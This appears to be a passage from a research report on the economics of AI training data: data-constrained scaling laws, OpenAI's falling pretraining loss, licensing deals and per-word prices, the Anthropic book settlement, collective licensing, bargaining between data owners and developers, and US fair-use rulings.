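P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks with the amount of distinct text. Even this simple version fitted the 2023 study's data better than the 2023 formula did.

Lovelace and colleagues then tested a more flexible version of their formula against the 2023 formula by training a model to each one's specifications. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the 2023 formula gave a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data, while theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model reached a lower perplexity, 17.7 compared with 19.3, so a developer short of text was better off with a bigger model than with more repetition.

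The number of times a model can usefully repeat its data depends on the training run. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text directly with fresh text in models of up to 361 million parameters. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300. Order also mattered, since going over one part of the dataset several times before moving to the next raised the loss considerably. By these results, Reflection's 2.3 passes over its code did little harm, while the openly licensed Comma model's 16 passes over some sources probably did some.

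### Spending compute to save text

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model can get if its developer has unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. The lowest loss they reached with standard methods was 3.75. Training for more passes over the data eventually made the models worse, and so did adding parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

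The first improvement was a much stronger dose of weight decay, a routine technique that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Larger models then got steadily better, following

loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters. This is the same exercise as the table at the start of the section, but with a formula fitted to scarce text. At 1.4 billion parameters the predicted loss is 3.47, and at 14 billion it is 3.43, already at the floor to two decimal places.

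Kim and colleagues got below that floor by training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. Each model seems to pick up somewhat different patterns. They estimated that with ever more and ever larger models, the loss would fall to 3.17, which standard methods could match only with 5.17 times as much text. That estimate relies on extrapolations built on other extrapolations, but five actual models with 1.4 billion parameters each still did as well as standard methods would with 3.75 times as much text. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage.

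Later work has found other ways to save data, all tested in small models. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* reports that rewriting 200 million real tokens many times had the same effect as using 1.48 times as much real text. Building longer documents from the rewrites raised this to up to 1.80 times. Xu and colleagues hid random words from the model during part of its training, which had the same effect as using about 1.3 times as much text.

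Kim and colleagues' most practical result is in mathematics. They took an existing 3-billion-parameter model and trained it further on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical web text. Eight such models together averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the whole collection in the ordinary way averaged 39.2. Kim and colleagues call this a 17.5-fold saving in data. This count is generous because it compares eight models trained with an improved method to one trained with the old method, and the improved method would presumably have done better still on all 73 billion tokens. A single model trained on the 4 billion tokens with the improved method scored 35.8.

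These savings are real, but a frontier developer can't use most of them yet because they require so much compute. For 200 million tokens, the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter would suggest a 10-million-parameter model, and the models with 1.4 billion parameters were 140 times that size. At the same proportion, 20 trillion tokens would require a model with 140 trillion parameters, and training it on eight passes over the text would take about 1.3 × 10^29 operations, some 270 times as many as the largest current runs. Methods like these will matter most to developers with little text, such as those working in Norwegian or on one company's records. For everyone else, they suggest that a future shortage of text would increase the compute needed for progress before it stopped progress altogether.

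### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

The most relevant evidence from a leading company is the set of losses that Pachocki published in November 2026 for 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7), GPT-4 about 0.91 (2.5) and the newest models less than 0.8 (less than 2.2).

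Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the record, with a break in February 2026. Since then the loss has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, the sevenfold acceleration mentioned earlier, but the second line uses less than a year of models. Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve twelve days after OpenAI's, and the loss also falls over time on that curve.

Some of the pattern could come from the measurement. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so a model can have a higher loss per token without predicting the whole text any worse. The change could hide some early progress, but it came long before the break in 2026. OpenAI also admits that its test sample is small,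 and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though the post considers this unlikely.

If the acceleration is real, there are at least three possible causes, and the record can't separate them.

Compute is one explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem and quickly put its unused compute to work. Better algorithms are another explanation. The same comment cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research. The commenter treats this account as the default that other explanations should have to improve on, without claiming it is certain. That seems fair, since the timing fits and the account doesn't require anything unusual.

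Better data could also have lowered the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code in the training mixture as an unglamorous choice that still brings gains. Because OpenAI tests its models on code, a mixture with more code would lower this loss even if the models got no better at anything else. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues described earlier, a mixture with 20 percent code lowered the loss on Python by 0.286, more than the total fall from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's newest models. Their model was tiny and the losses are on different scales, but the result shows how sensitive a loss measured on code can be to the training mixture.

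Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs. To separate data from algorithms, OpenAI would also have to test old and new recipes with both old and new data, as Patel and Han did. They found that improvements in data and algorithms were largely independent, but they warn against reading too much into data's larger share, because model research may have contributed mainly by making very large training runs possible.

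Even a perfect experiment might not fully separate gains from algorithms from gains from compute, because a gain can depend on both. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves about 10 percent of the compute in a small run but three quarters of it in a run 100,000 times as large.

In December 2024, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever told a machine learning conference that the field had reached "peak data". OpenAI's pretraining loss had barely moved since GPT-4, and it was still about the same at GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4. In 2026, the loss started falling faster than ever. That would be surprising if a shortage of text had caused the plateau, unless synthetic text or better selection had removed the shortage. In either case, the supply of human text did not stop pretraining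 from improving.

### What developers spend on each

Developers spend far more on compute than on data. By the figures in the previous section, the amount Anthropic had discussed spending on practice environments over a year would be about 2.5 percent of what it now spends each year on compute and infrastructure.

This comparison makes data look cheaper than it is. The compute bill covers serving customers, not just training, and the data figure leaves out licences, expert-made examples and the salaries of the people who clean and select text. Still, these corrections would have to be enormous to bring the two figures close together.

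Developers collected most of their text without paying for it, so a small data bill doesn't show that data matters little. It does suggest that they expect another billion dollars to help most if spent on compute. This is partly because they can buy chips in large numbers, but nobody can sell them another body of text as large as the web. As long as that is so, whoever controls the supply of chips has more power over a frontier developer than the owner of any one archive.

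### What the writing would cost at fair wages

Data would be a larger expense than compute if developers had to pay for the labour that went into the text. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data* (2025), Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write from scratch the training data for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at deliberately low wages, the writing would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. Kandpal and Raffel conclude that paying the people who produced the data should be the largest expense in building a model.

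The main objection is that the cost of producing something is not its marginal value. Suppose again that owners withdraw 1 percent of a corpus of 20 trillion tokens. Paying people $10 an hour to write the same amount of new text would cost $1.5 billion, assuming 1,000 words an hour and three quarters of a word per token. But by the scaling law, the developer of a 70-billion-parameter model could make up for the missing text by making the model about 0.4 percent larger. Training would take slightly less compute, because there would be 1 percent less text to process. The larger model would cost slightly more to run, but the developer would not pay $1.5 billion to avoid that extra cost.

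Most of the writers also had other reasons to write, and some had already been paid. This greatly affects the price of their text, because it already exists and costs almost nothing to copy. It has little bearing on whether the writers deserve a share of the proceeds, which is a question of fairness that can't be settled with scaling laws.

Kandpal and Raffel's estimate would be closer to a market price if all the text disappeared at once. A developer with nothing to train on could not make up for the loss with a larger model, and would have to pay people to write more. The wage bill is therefore roughly the most that all the writers could demand if they could bargain as a group.

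## What have AI developers paid for training data, and to whom?

AI developers have paid for only a small part of the text they train on, and most of the money we can trace went to large publishers and platforms. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) compiles 73 publicly known data deals, with disclosed payments totaling $677.3 million. Anthropic agreed to pay more than twice that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. In 2026, developers began shifting their licensing money from training toward fresh material that a chatbot can look up and cite.

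### The known deals

Jia and colleagues found no public payment figure for 57 of the 73 deals. They warn that their sample leans towards large, English-language and American agreements, and that many other deals are private. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 deals and Google in six. News was sold most often (26 deals), followed by images (16), academic work (15) and material from platforms' users (14). A few contracts dominate the known total. The $250 million or more that OpenAI promised News Corp, owner of the Wall Street Journal, would be over a third of it.

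Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, who mapped 78 deals and listed the main ones from 2020 to 2025, distinguish five ways of setting a price:

- a price per unit, such as a book, a song or a minute of video
- a flat fee for access to a whole archive or feed, usually for a limited time
- a fee for a service, such as labelling or cleaning existing data
- a commission for new data, as with the expert-made tasks described earlier
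- no price, for public collections such as Common Crawl

They also describe a kind of barter, in which people get a free service and the platform gets the right to use what they write. Reddit acquired its users' posts this way and then sold access to them.

The table draws on the list by Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, except for News Corp's deal with Meta. The Wall Street Journal reported that deal in March 2026, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026).

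| Seller and buyer | Date | Sum | Term | What the buyer got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp to OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million, partly in credits | 5 years | News archive and other content |
| News Corp to Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | 3 years | News content |
| Dotdash Meredith to OpenAI | May 2024 | At least $16 million a year | Not given | Magazine archives |
| Reddit to Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year | Not given | Users' posts, as a continuing feed |
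| HarperCollins to Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 a title | Not given | Non-fiction books for training |
| Wiley to Anthropic, Amazon and Perplexity | 2024 | $23 million | Limited, length not given | Scientific publications |
| Shutterstock to Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple | 2021–2024 | $25–30 million per deal | Several years | Stock images and video |
| Freepik to unnamed AI companies | 2024 | About $6 million | Not given | About 200 million images |
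| Audius and independent labels to European music AI companies | 2024 | €0.30–2.00 a track | Not given | Songs |
| SourceAudio to ElevenLabs and Music.AI | July 2025 | $10 million | Several years | Millions of songs |

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list OpenAI's contract with News Corp as exclusive. The exclusivity must have limits, since News Corp sold content to Meta less than two years later.

### What that comes to per word

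Three of these deals convert into unit prices, with some assumptions about volume:

- Books: if a HarperCollins title has 80,000 words, Microsoft pays $5,000 / 80,000, or 6.25 cents a word.
- Forum posts: the Dolma corpus, described earlier, has about 93 billion tokens from Reddit (3 percent of 3.1 trillion), or roughly 70 billion words. Google pays $60 million / 70 billion, or just under 0.09 cents a word for a year's access.
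- Images: Freepik's buyers paid $6 million / 200 million, or 3 cents an image.

The Reddit figure is probably too high, because Dolma holds only part of the site and Google also gets new posts.

A word in a book therefore cost about 70 times as much as a word on Reddit, but this doesn't show that it was 70 times as useful. Under a flat fee, the price per word depends mainly on how much text the seller has. If Reddit's users had written twice as much and the fee had stayed the same, each word would have cost half as much.

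Microsoft paid 6.25 cents a word for permission to use existing books. That is about six times what it would cost to pay someone $10 an hour to write new text, which comes to 1 cent a word on the assumptions in the previous section. At Microsoft's rate, a corpus of 20 trillion tokens would cost about $940 billion. A developer can pay that rate for a small selection of books, but not for most of its training data.

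### The Anthropic book settlement

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries. A federal judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) relays this arithmetic from the author Courtney Milan:

- lawyers' fees, expenses, administration and awards to the lead plaintiffs: $122.5 million
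- left for authors and publishers: $1,377.5 million
- works claimed: 440,490
- payment per work: $3,127

For most trade books, the author and publisher split the settlement money evenly by default, so an author gets about $1,560. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* puts the first instalment, due in late November, at $2,203.56 per work. The rest is due after Anthropic pays the remaining money into the fund.

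The settlement was about how Anthropic had obtained the books, so $3,127 is not a reliable price for a book as training data, even though HarperCollins got a similar amount. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that an earlier ruling found that training on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate sites.

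Anthropic was also paying to avoid a much larger loss. Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement* explains that US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. The maximum for the roughly 482,000 books covered would have been $72.3 billion, or 48 times the settlement. The authors risked winning far less than the settlement if they went to trial.

The rules for who got paid had little to do with training either. A book needed an ISBN or an Amazon identifier. It also had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication and before Anthropic downloaded it, according to Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Only about 7 percent of the estimated seven million works in the pirate libraries qualified. Each qualifying work earns the same amount, whatever its length or quality, while an unregistered textbook earns nothing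 even if it improved the model more than any of them.

This settlement covers only Anthropic's past acquisition and copying of pirated books, whereas a market price would normally also include permission for future use. The Authors Guild stresses that the settlement does not cap later claims.

### Who gets paid

Only six of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues collected mention sharing revenue with the people who made the material. The amount is public for only one such payment, $2,500, which is probably an author's half of the HarperCollins price. Reddit had signed data licences worth $203 million by early 2024, and its users got none of the money.

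Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that creators got paid in seven of 24 major deals. That share is higher partly because their list includes several sales by the book, song or minute of video, where it is easy to tell whose work the buyer took. Both counts could miss private arrangements, since publishers rarely disclose their terms. The French newspaper Le Monde is an exception among news publishers in giving its journalists 25 percent of its AI licensing revenue, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas credit to union pressure.

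European licensing can also leave out the people who made the work, according to a legal paper described in Rijo (2026), *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*. The fees go to whoever holds the rights, often a publisher or record label.

Small owners rarely get an individual deal because they have too little material to interest a large developer. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, argues in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that medium-sized publishers may be in the worst position. He says large publishers have lawyers and small ones mostly want readers to discover them, but those in the middle have neither advantage.

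Licensing payments are almost pure profit for the publishers that get a deal. OpenAI pays News Corp an average of about $50 million a year, roughly half a percent of News Corp's annual revenue as projected from its latest quarter. Kelly argues that these payments could still exceed the profit of most of the company's publications.

### From training to answers

To answer a question about last night's election results, a chatbot has to search for current pages, because its training data was collected months ago. The product adds the text of those pages to the model's input, and the model writes an answer from it, often with a citation. The model's parameters don't change. A developer that licenses an archive for training can copy it once, but it needs continuing access to answer questions about the news.

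Developers seem to be increasingly paying for this second kind of use, based on Kelly's log. In 2024, the vast majority of announced deals included training. By September 2026, training was the main emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so the real shift may be smaller than the gap between these figures. Kelly doesn't expect training deals to disappear, because people keep recording more of the world.

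The Associated Press is a clearer example of the change. In 2023, it licensed its archive to OpenAI. In January 2025, Google said the agency would supply a real-time feed for its Gemini assistant. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude answered questions on US election night with live polling data credited to the agency. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, relays Adweek's report that Anthropic and the agency had signed a deal just before the vote. The terms are secret, and Adweek did not report that Anthropic had also bought the archive. That August, media executives had said Anthropic planned no such deals because it believed its use of publishers' content was fair use, which US law allows without permission.

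Condé Nast's new multi-year deal with Meta is less clear evidence. The price and permitted uses are not public, and Meta's earlier deals, in December 2025, were to incorporate publishers' content into its Llama model. But Davies connects the deal to Meta's new assistant, Muse, whose users ask about news, sport and shopping. A consultant she interviewed thinks Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism could support the shopping features. Another Meta partner, People Inc., calls its own deal "all-you-can-eat" access for a flat fee.

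Other publishers have signed deals that tie payment to use. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* that Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express, signed a usage-based deal with Amazon for its Nova model and Alexa assistant. Yelp's deal with OpenAI brings it customers. For example, a user who asks ChatGPT for a plumber can press a button to request a quote through Yelp.

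### Paying by use

It is much easier to pay by use for pages a chatbot fetches to answer a question than for documents it was trained on. A search system can record which pages it fetched, whereas influence functions give only rough estimates of which training documents affected an answer. But someone still has to decide how much each fetched page mattered. If a chatbot fetches five reports of the same election result, leave-one-out and Shapley values would give different estimates of how much each report mattered, as they did for the duplicate archives.

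Google is testing a scheme that pays publishers when their content contributes "significantly" to an AI answer. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that participants see a monthly sum but not how Google calculated it. Google has approached at least dozens of publishers, and the scheme has appealed more to small and medium-sized publishers than to large ones. Critics suspect that its main purpose is to give Google legal cover.

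The Internet Licensing Collective, a nonprofit run by publishers, wants to make such payments to thousands of them at once. It launched in November 2026 with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and platforms, and with Yahoo's answer tool Scout as its first customer, as Schwartz (2026), in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*, reports. The licence divides money in three steps:

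1. Yahoo pays a single fee for access to the members' content. The amount is secret, but it depends on revenue, and Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, quotes the co-founder Doug Leeds as saying that the percentage rises as revenue grows.
2. The collective keeps part of the money for its costs, as the music collective ASCAP does. It charges members no dues, according to WAN-IFRA (2026), a news publishers' association.
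3. Publishers share the rest according to how much of their content Yahoo uses and whether it credits them. In an example from Guaglione's article, quoted by Deck (2026) for Nieman Lab, using a publisher's content to check a fact may earn it less than displaying detailed election results with credit.

Suppose the fee is $2 million and the collective keeps 10 percent. One publisher's content helps with 100,000 uncredited fact checks, and another's appears with credit in 50,000 answers. If a credited appearance counts four times as much as a fact check, the first publisher has 100,000 points and the second 200,000. They would get $600,000 and $1.2 million if they were the only members. Split equally among 3,000 members, the same $1.8 million would come to $600 each. (All the amounts and weights here are invented.)

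The consultancy Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could earn publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. It based the estimate on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues and a model that uses scaling laws. No developer is known to have agreed to pay such a share, and the collective launched with only Yahoo as a customer.

The News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) lists two older collective schemes. One, from the Copyright Clearance Center, covers training. The other is from ProRata, which uses its own attribution technology to decide what each publisher contributed to an answer. As far as Kelly knows, ProRata had not paid its publishers by September 2026.

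### What a price reveals about value

While the law is unsettled, part of a licence fee may be payment for legal safety. Suppose a book adds nothing to a model, and the developer thinks that using it without permission carries a 4 percent risk of having to pay $150,000. The expected loss is $6,000, so a $5,000 licence is worth buying. If the courts ruled that developers could train on books for free, the developer might refuse to pay even for a very useful one.

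A book of average quality would be worth only a small part of the $5,000. By the calculation in the previous section, a developer could make up for losing one such book by making its model about two billionths larger, which would add about $20 a year if running the model cost $10 billion a year. Microsoft must therefore have expected the HarperCollins books to be far better than average text, or have been paying for something else, but we can't tell which from the price alone.

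Many deals also combine several things in one price. OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for its own services. The Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement, so any payment could cover both past use and future access.

Even without legal risk, buyers would struggle to find the right price, because they can't judge a dataset without examining it, and once they have, they may be able to copy it. Jia and colleagues propose testing samples in a secure system, using small models to measure how much the data improves performance. Scaling laws would then be used to predict the gain for a large model, which would guide the price, and something like the Shapley value would be used to divide the payment among contributors. They have not built this system, and they acknowledge that it could drive down the price of data that is easy to replace.

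Prices are better evidence of what data is worth to developers when they could not have obtained it without paying. Developers have bought unpublished videos from their creators for $1 to $4 a minute, about $5 million in total, which implies at least 1.25 million minutes of footage. Since the developers had not already copied the videos, they were probably not paying to avoid a lawsuit. The footage was worth at least the price to them, but it may have been worth much more, because many people could film something similar and competition among them may have kept the price down.

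## When can data owners hold out for a better price?

A data owner can hold out for a better price if the developer would lose a lot without the data and has no cheap way to replace it or to use it without paying. Few individual owners of ordinary text are in that position. A group could be, but only if nearly everyone with similar material joined and the courts made unlicensed use expensive. The publishers' coalitions of 2026 are still far too small to control the supply of English text, and American judges disagree about how far the law protects owners from unlicensed use.

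### The most a developer would pay

The three archives from the section on single documents show what determines the price. Archives A and B hold the same facts, which add 10 points to a benchmark score. Archive C holds facts found nowhere else, which add 4 points. Suppose each point is worth $1 million to the developer.

The owner of C can ask for up to $4 million, because at a higher price the developer would be better off without C. If selling a licence would cost the owner $1 million in lost subscriptions, the price will fall between $1 million and $4 million, depending mostly on which side loses less by waiting.

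The owners of A and B have more valuable facts but a weaker bargaining position. If A's owner asks for $5 million, B's owner can offer the same facts for $4 million, and A's owner can then go down to $3 million. The price stops falling near an owner's cost of selling, which can be close to nothing for an archive that already exists. A company that owned both archives could ask for up to $10 million. The Shapley value gave A and B credit for 5 points each, but that credit doesn't raise the price either owner can get while the other is selling the same facts.

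Most real archives overlap only partly. Suppose A and B each hold facts worth $10 million, and $9 million worth of those facts are in both. Together the two archives are worth $11 million. If the owners sell separately, each can charge only for the $1 million worth of facts that the other lacks, so they can get at most $2 million in total. If they sell together, they can get up to $11 million.

In *Too Much Data* (2022), the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues describe a related effect in the market for personal data. If two people are alike, data about one reveals something about the other. With a correlation of 0.9 between them, knowing the first person exactly removes 0.9², or 81 percent, of the uncertainty about the second. The second person's data then adds only 19 percent of what it would have added alone, and she has only 19 percent of her privacy left to protect. If she valued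 her privacy at $10 before, she would now accept $1.90. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that people can sell too much data at prices far below what their privacy is worth to them. Similarly, a newspaper has less to sell and less to protect once its scoop has appeared on other sites.

Going without the data is only one of the developer's alternatives. It may also be able to replace the data, or to use it without permission and risk a lawsuit. It won't pay more than the cheapest of these would cost:

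highest price = the smallest of V, R and p × F

Suppose a developer would lose $10 million by going without the data (V), could replace it for $3 million (R), and sees a 5 percent chance (p) of losing in court and having to pay $20 million (F). The expected legal bill is $1 million, which is the most the owner can get. If a new ruling raises the chance to 50 percent, the expected bill rises to $10 million, but the highest price rises only to $3 million, because the developer would replace the data rather than pay more. A legal victory therefore helps owners of unique material much more than owners of ordinary text.

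### Many owners, one buyer

Contracts also cost money to make. Suppose a million books are together worth $100 million to a developer, or $100 each. If it costs $200 per book to find the author, check who holds the rights and sign a contract, the developer won't buy any of the books, even from authors who would give theirs away. If an organisation could arrange licences for all of them for $10 million, $90 million would be left for the developer and the authors to share.

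Several people may also hold rights in the same book. Suppose a book is worth $3,000 to the developer, which needs permission from all three rights holders: the author, an American publisher and a British one. If each holds out for $1,500, the total is $4,500, so the deal fails and nobody is paid. The developer can usually buy a different book, so holding out mostly hurts the rights holders.

Owners of similar material have the opposite problem, because one of them can undercut the rest. Suppose 100 newspapers have the same facts, worth $10 million in total to a developer, and agree to sell only as a group. At best, each gets $100,000. A newspaper that leaves the group and sells its archive for $1 million gets ten times as much. The developer saves $9 million, and the other 99 newspapers get nothing.

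Overlap also makes it harder for owners to refuse together, as the earlier calculation with books showed. If owners refuse at random, the share needed to remove half of the facts is 0.5^(1/k), where k is the number of sources for each fact.

| Sources for each fact | Share of owners who must refuse to remove half of the facts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 20 | 97% |
| 100 | 99.3% |

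### Data strikes

*Data Leverage* (2021), by Nick Vincent and colleagues, discusses three ways people can use their data to put pressure on a company. They can withhold or delete it, which is called a data strike, damage it on purpose, or give it to a competitor. In a second 2021 paper, Vincent and Brent Hecht simulated the third tactic, which they call conscious data contribution. In some cases, when 20 percent of users gave their data to a small competitor, its product got 80 percent of the way to the best performance the original company could achieve.

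If a random 20 percent of the data provides 80 percent of the benefit, users can help a competitor substantially even if only a fifth of them share their data with it. But a strike would have little effect, because the original company would keep about 80 percent of the benefit even if four fifths of its users deleted their data. The simulations covered products such as recommendation systems. For language models, the scaling law suggests that removing half of a very large corpus would also barely raise the loss.

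(Hecht later became a director of applied science at Microsoft. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, quotes a memo from early 2023 in which he warned that millions of people would soon see the training of large models as "an astonishing theft" of their work.)

A small group has much more power to add something to a model than to take something away. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Moritz Hardt and colleagues studied groups that change their data in a coordinated way. For example, freelancers might put the same unusual character in their CVs so that a platform's model learns to link it with a certain skill. For a model that learns perfectly from its data, a simplified version of their result is

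success rate ≥ 1 − ξ × (1 − α)/α

where α is the group's share of the data and ξ is how often the signal appears in everyone else's. If the group supplies 1 percent of the data and the signal otherwise appears in one item in 10,000, the success rate is at least 1 − 0.0001 × 99, or 99 percent. Hardt and colleagues confirmed the pattern in over 2,000 training runs on CVs from a freelancing platform.

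The group's planted signal works because it is rare and nobody else's data contradicts it. When data owners strike instead, developers can usually find the withheld facts elsewhere. But planting signals is a poor way to get paid, because a developer can filter out the odd text once it finds it, and a publisher that damages its own articles also harms its readers.

### What the courts have decided

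In the US, the expected cost of using text without permission depends largely on whether courts would consider it fair use. They weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for it.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use, but that storing over seven million pirated books in a "central library" was not. Anthropic then agreed to the settlement described in the previous section. By final approval, more than 91 percent of the authors and publishers covered had claimed their share, according to Anthropic. The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that some authors and publishers opted out and are suing separately. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty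 Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that one appeal over lawyers' fees has reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, though he thought training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The writers who sued had argued mainly that Meta's unlicensed use harmed the market for selling their books as training data. Chhabria held that they were not entitled to that market, whether or not it existed.

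Chhabria rejected the argument about a market for training licences because he considered it circular. Anyone who copies without permission deprives the owner of a fee for that copying. If the lost fee counted as harm to the market, every owner would win on the fourth fair use factor, even though the court still has to decide whether the copying requires a fee at all. Courts therefore don't count lost fees for a transformative use, meaning one with a new purpose, and Chhabria considered AI training highly transformative. Alsup had also rejected the argument.

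Chhabria thought a different argument could often win. A model trained on books can produce endless competing books, which may reduce human authors' sales even if the model copies none of their sentences. He expected this to hurt typical romance and spy novels more than the work of famous authors. The thirteen writers lost because they had presented almost no evidence of this harm. Alsup had compared such competition to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which Chhabria called an "inapt analogy".

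If other judges follow Chhabria, an owner's legal position will depend more on how much a model's output hurts a work's sales than on how much the work improves the model. A romance novelist whose books add almost nothing to a model could have a stronger claim than an owner of valuable technical texts that people keep buying anyway. Licence fees would then be an even worse measure of the data's value.

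A third case went further in the owner's favour. Ross Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw and trained it on about 25,000 memos. Many of the memos took their questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. In February 2025, the trial court ruled against Ross, partly because Ross had not shown that there was no potential market for training data, as Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed the ruling in September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, emphasised that Ross wanted to compete directly and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

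Thomson Reuters had refused to sell Ross a licence, and its lawyers cited Ross's payments to another company as evidence of a market, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. The refusal makes sense in the bargaining model because Ross hoped to replace Westlaw, and a licence might have cost Thomson Reuters more in lost customers than Ross could have paid. Some owners refuse to sell even when their data is valuable to the buyer, because no price the buyer could pay would cover their losses.

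The ruling doesn't settle the question for chatbots, because Ross's system only returned passages from existing court opinions. Lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in pending cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents creators, filed a brief in one of these cases, the combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York, arguing that licensing markets exist and that harm to them should count. The US Department of Justice has sided with developers on training, Pachal reports, though it conceded that an output reconstructing an original work may not be transformative.

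The writers in *Kadrey* asked Judge Chhabria in June 2026 to let them appeal, as MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reports. In October, he took over three later suits by authors against Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026).

This uncertainty can prevent deals that both sides would otherwise want. Suppose $20 million is at stake and a trial would cost each side $3 million. An owner who sees a 60 percent chance of winning expects $12 million minus costs, so won't settle for less than $9 million. A developer who puts the owner's chances at 10 percent expects to lose $2 million plus costs, so won't pay more than $5 million. They can't agree until a ruling brings their expectations closer.

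Even owners who clearly win in court might not be able to stop a developer from using their data. Chhabria notes that a developer that loses on fair use will often just have to pay for a licence, and has to stop only if it can't or won't pay. If a court sets the licence fee, an owner gains little by holding out for more.

### Why Meta stopped trying to buy books

Meta's attempt to license books, described in Chhabria's order, illustrates the whole model. Meta approached several major publishers, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. That amount would have licensed 20,000 titles at the price HarperCollins later got from Microsoft.

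Divided ownership complicated the talks. Authors usually held the AI rights, and when publishers held them, it was often only for certain regions. No organisation could license the authors' rights collectively. Some publishers apparently never replied, and only one proposed a price.

Meta also had an alternative to licensing books. In October 2022, it had downloaded the pirate library LibGen to find out whether books were worth buying. In spring 2023, after the question went to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the pirated copies. After the catalogue comparison described earlier, it stopped looking for licences.

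The order supports two explanations, and both seem right. Contracting with so many authors was difficult and expensive, and free copies were easy to download. A collective licence would have solved the first problem, but Meta would still have compared its price with the expected cost of piracy. A stricter law would have made piracy less attractive without giving Meta anyone to buy from.

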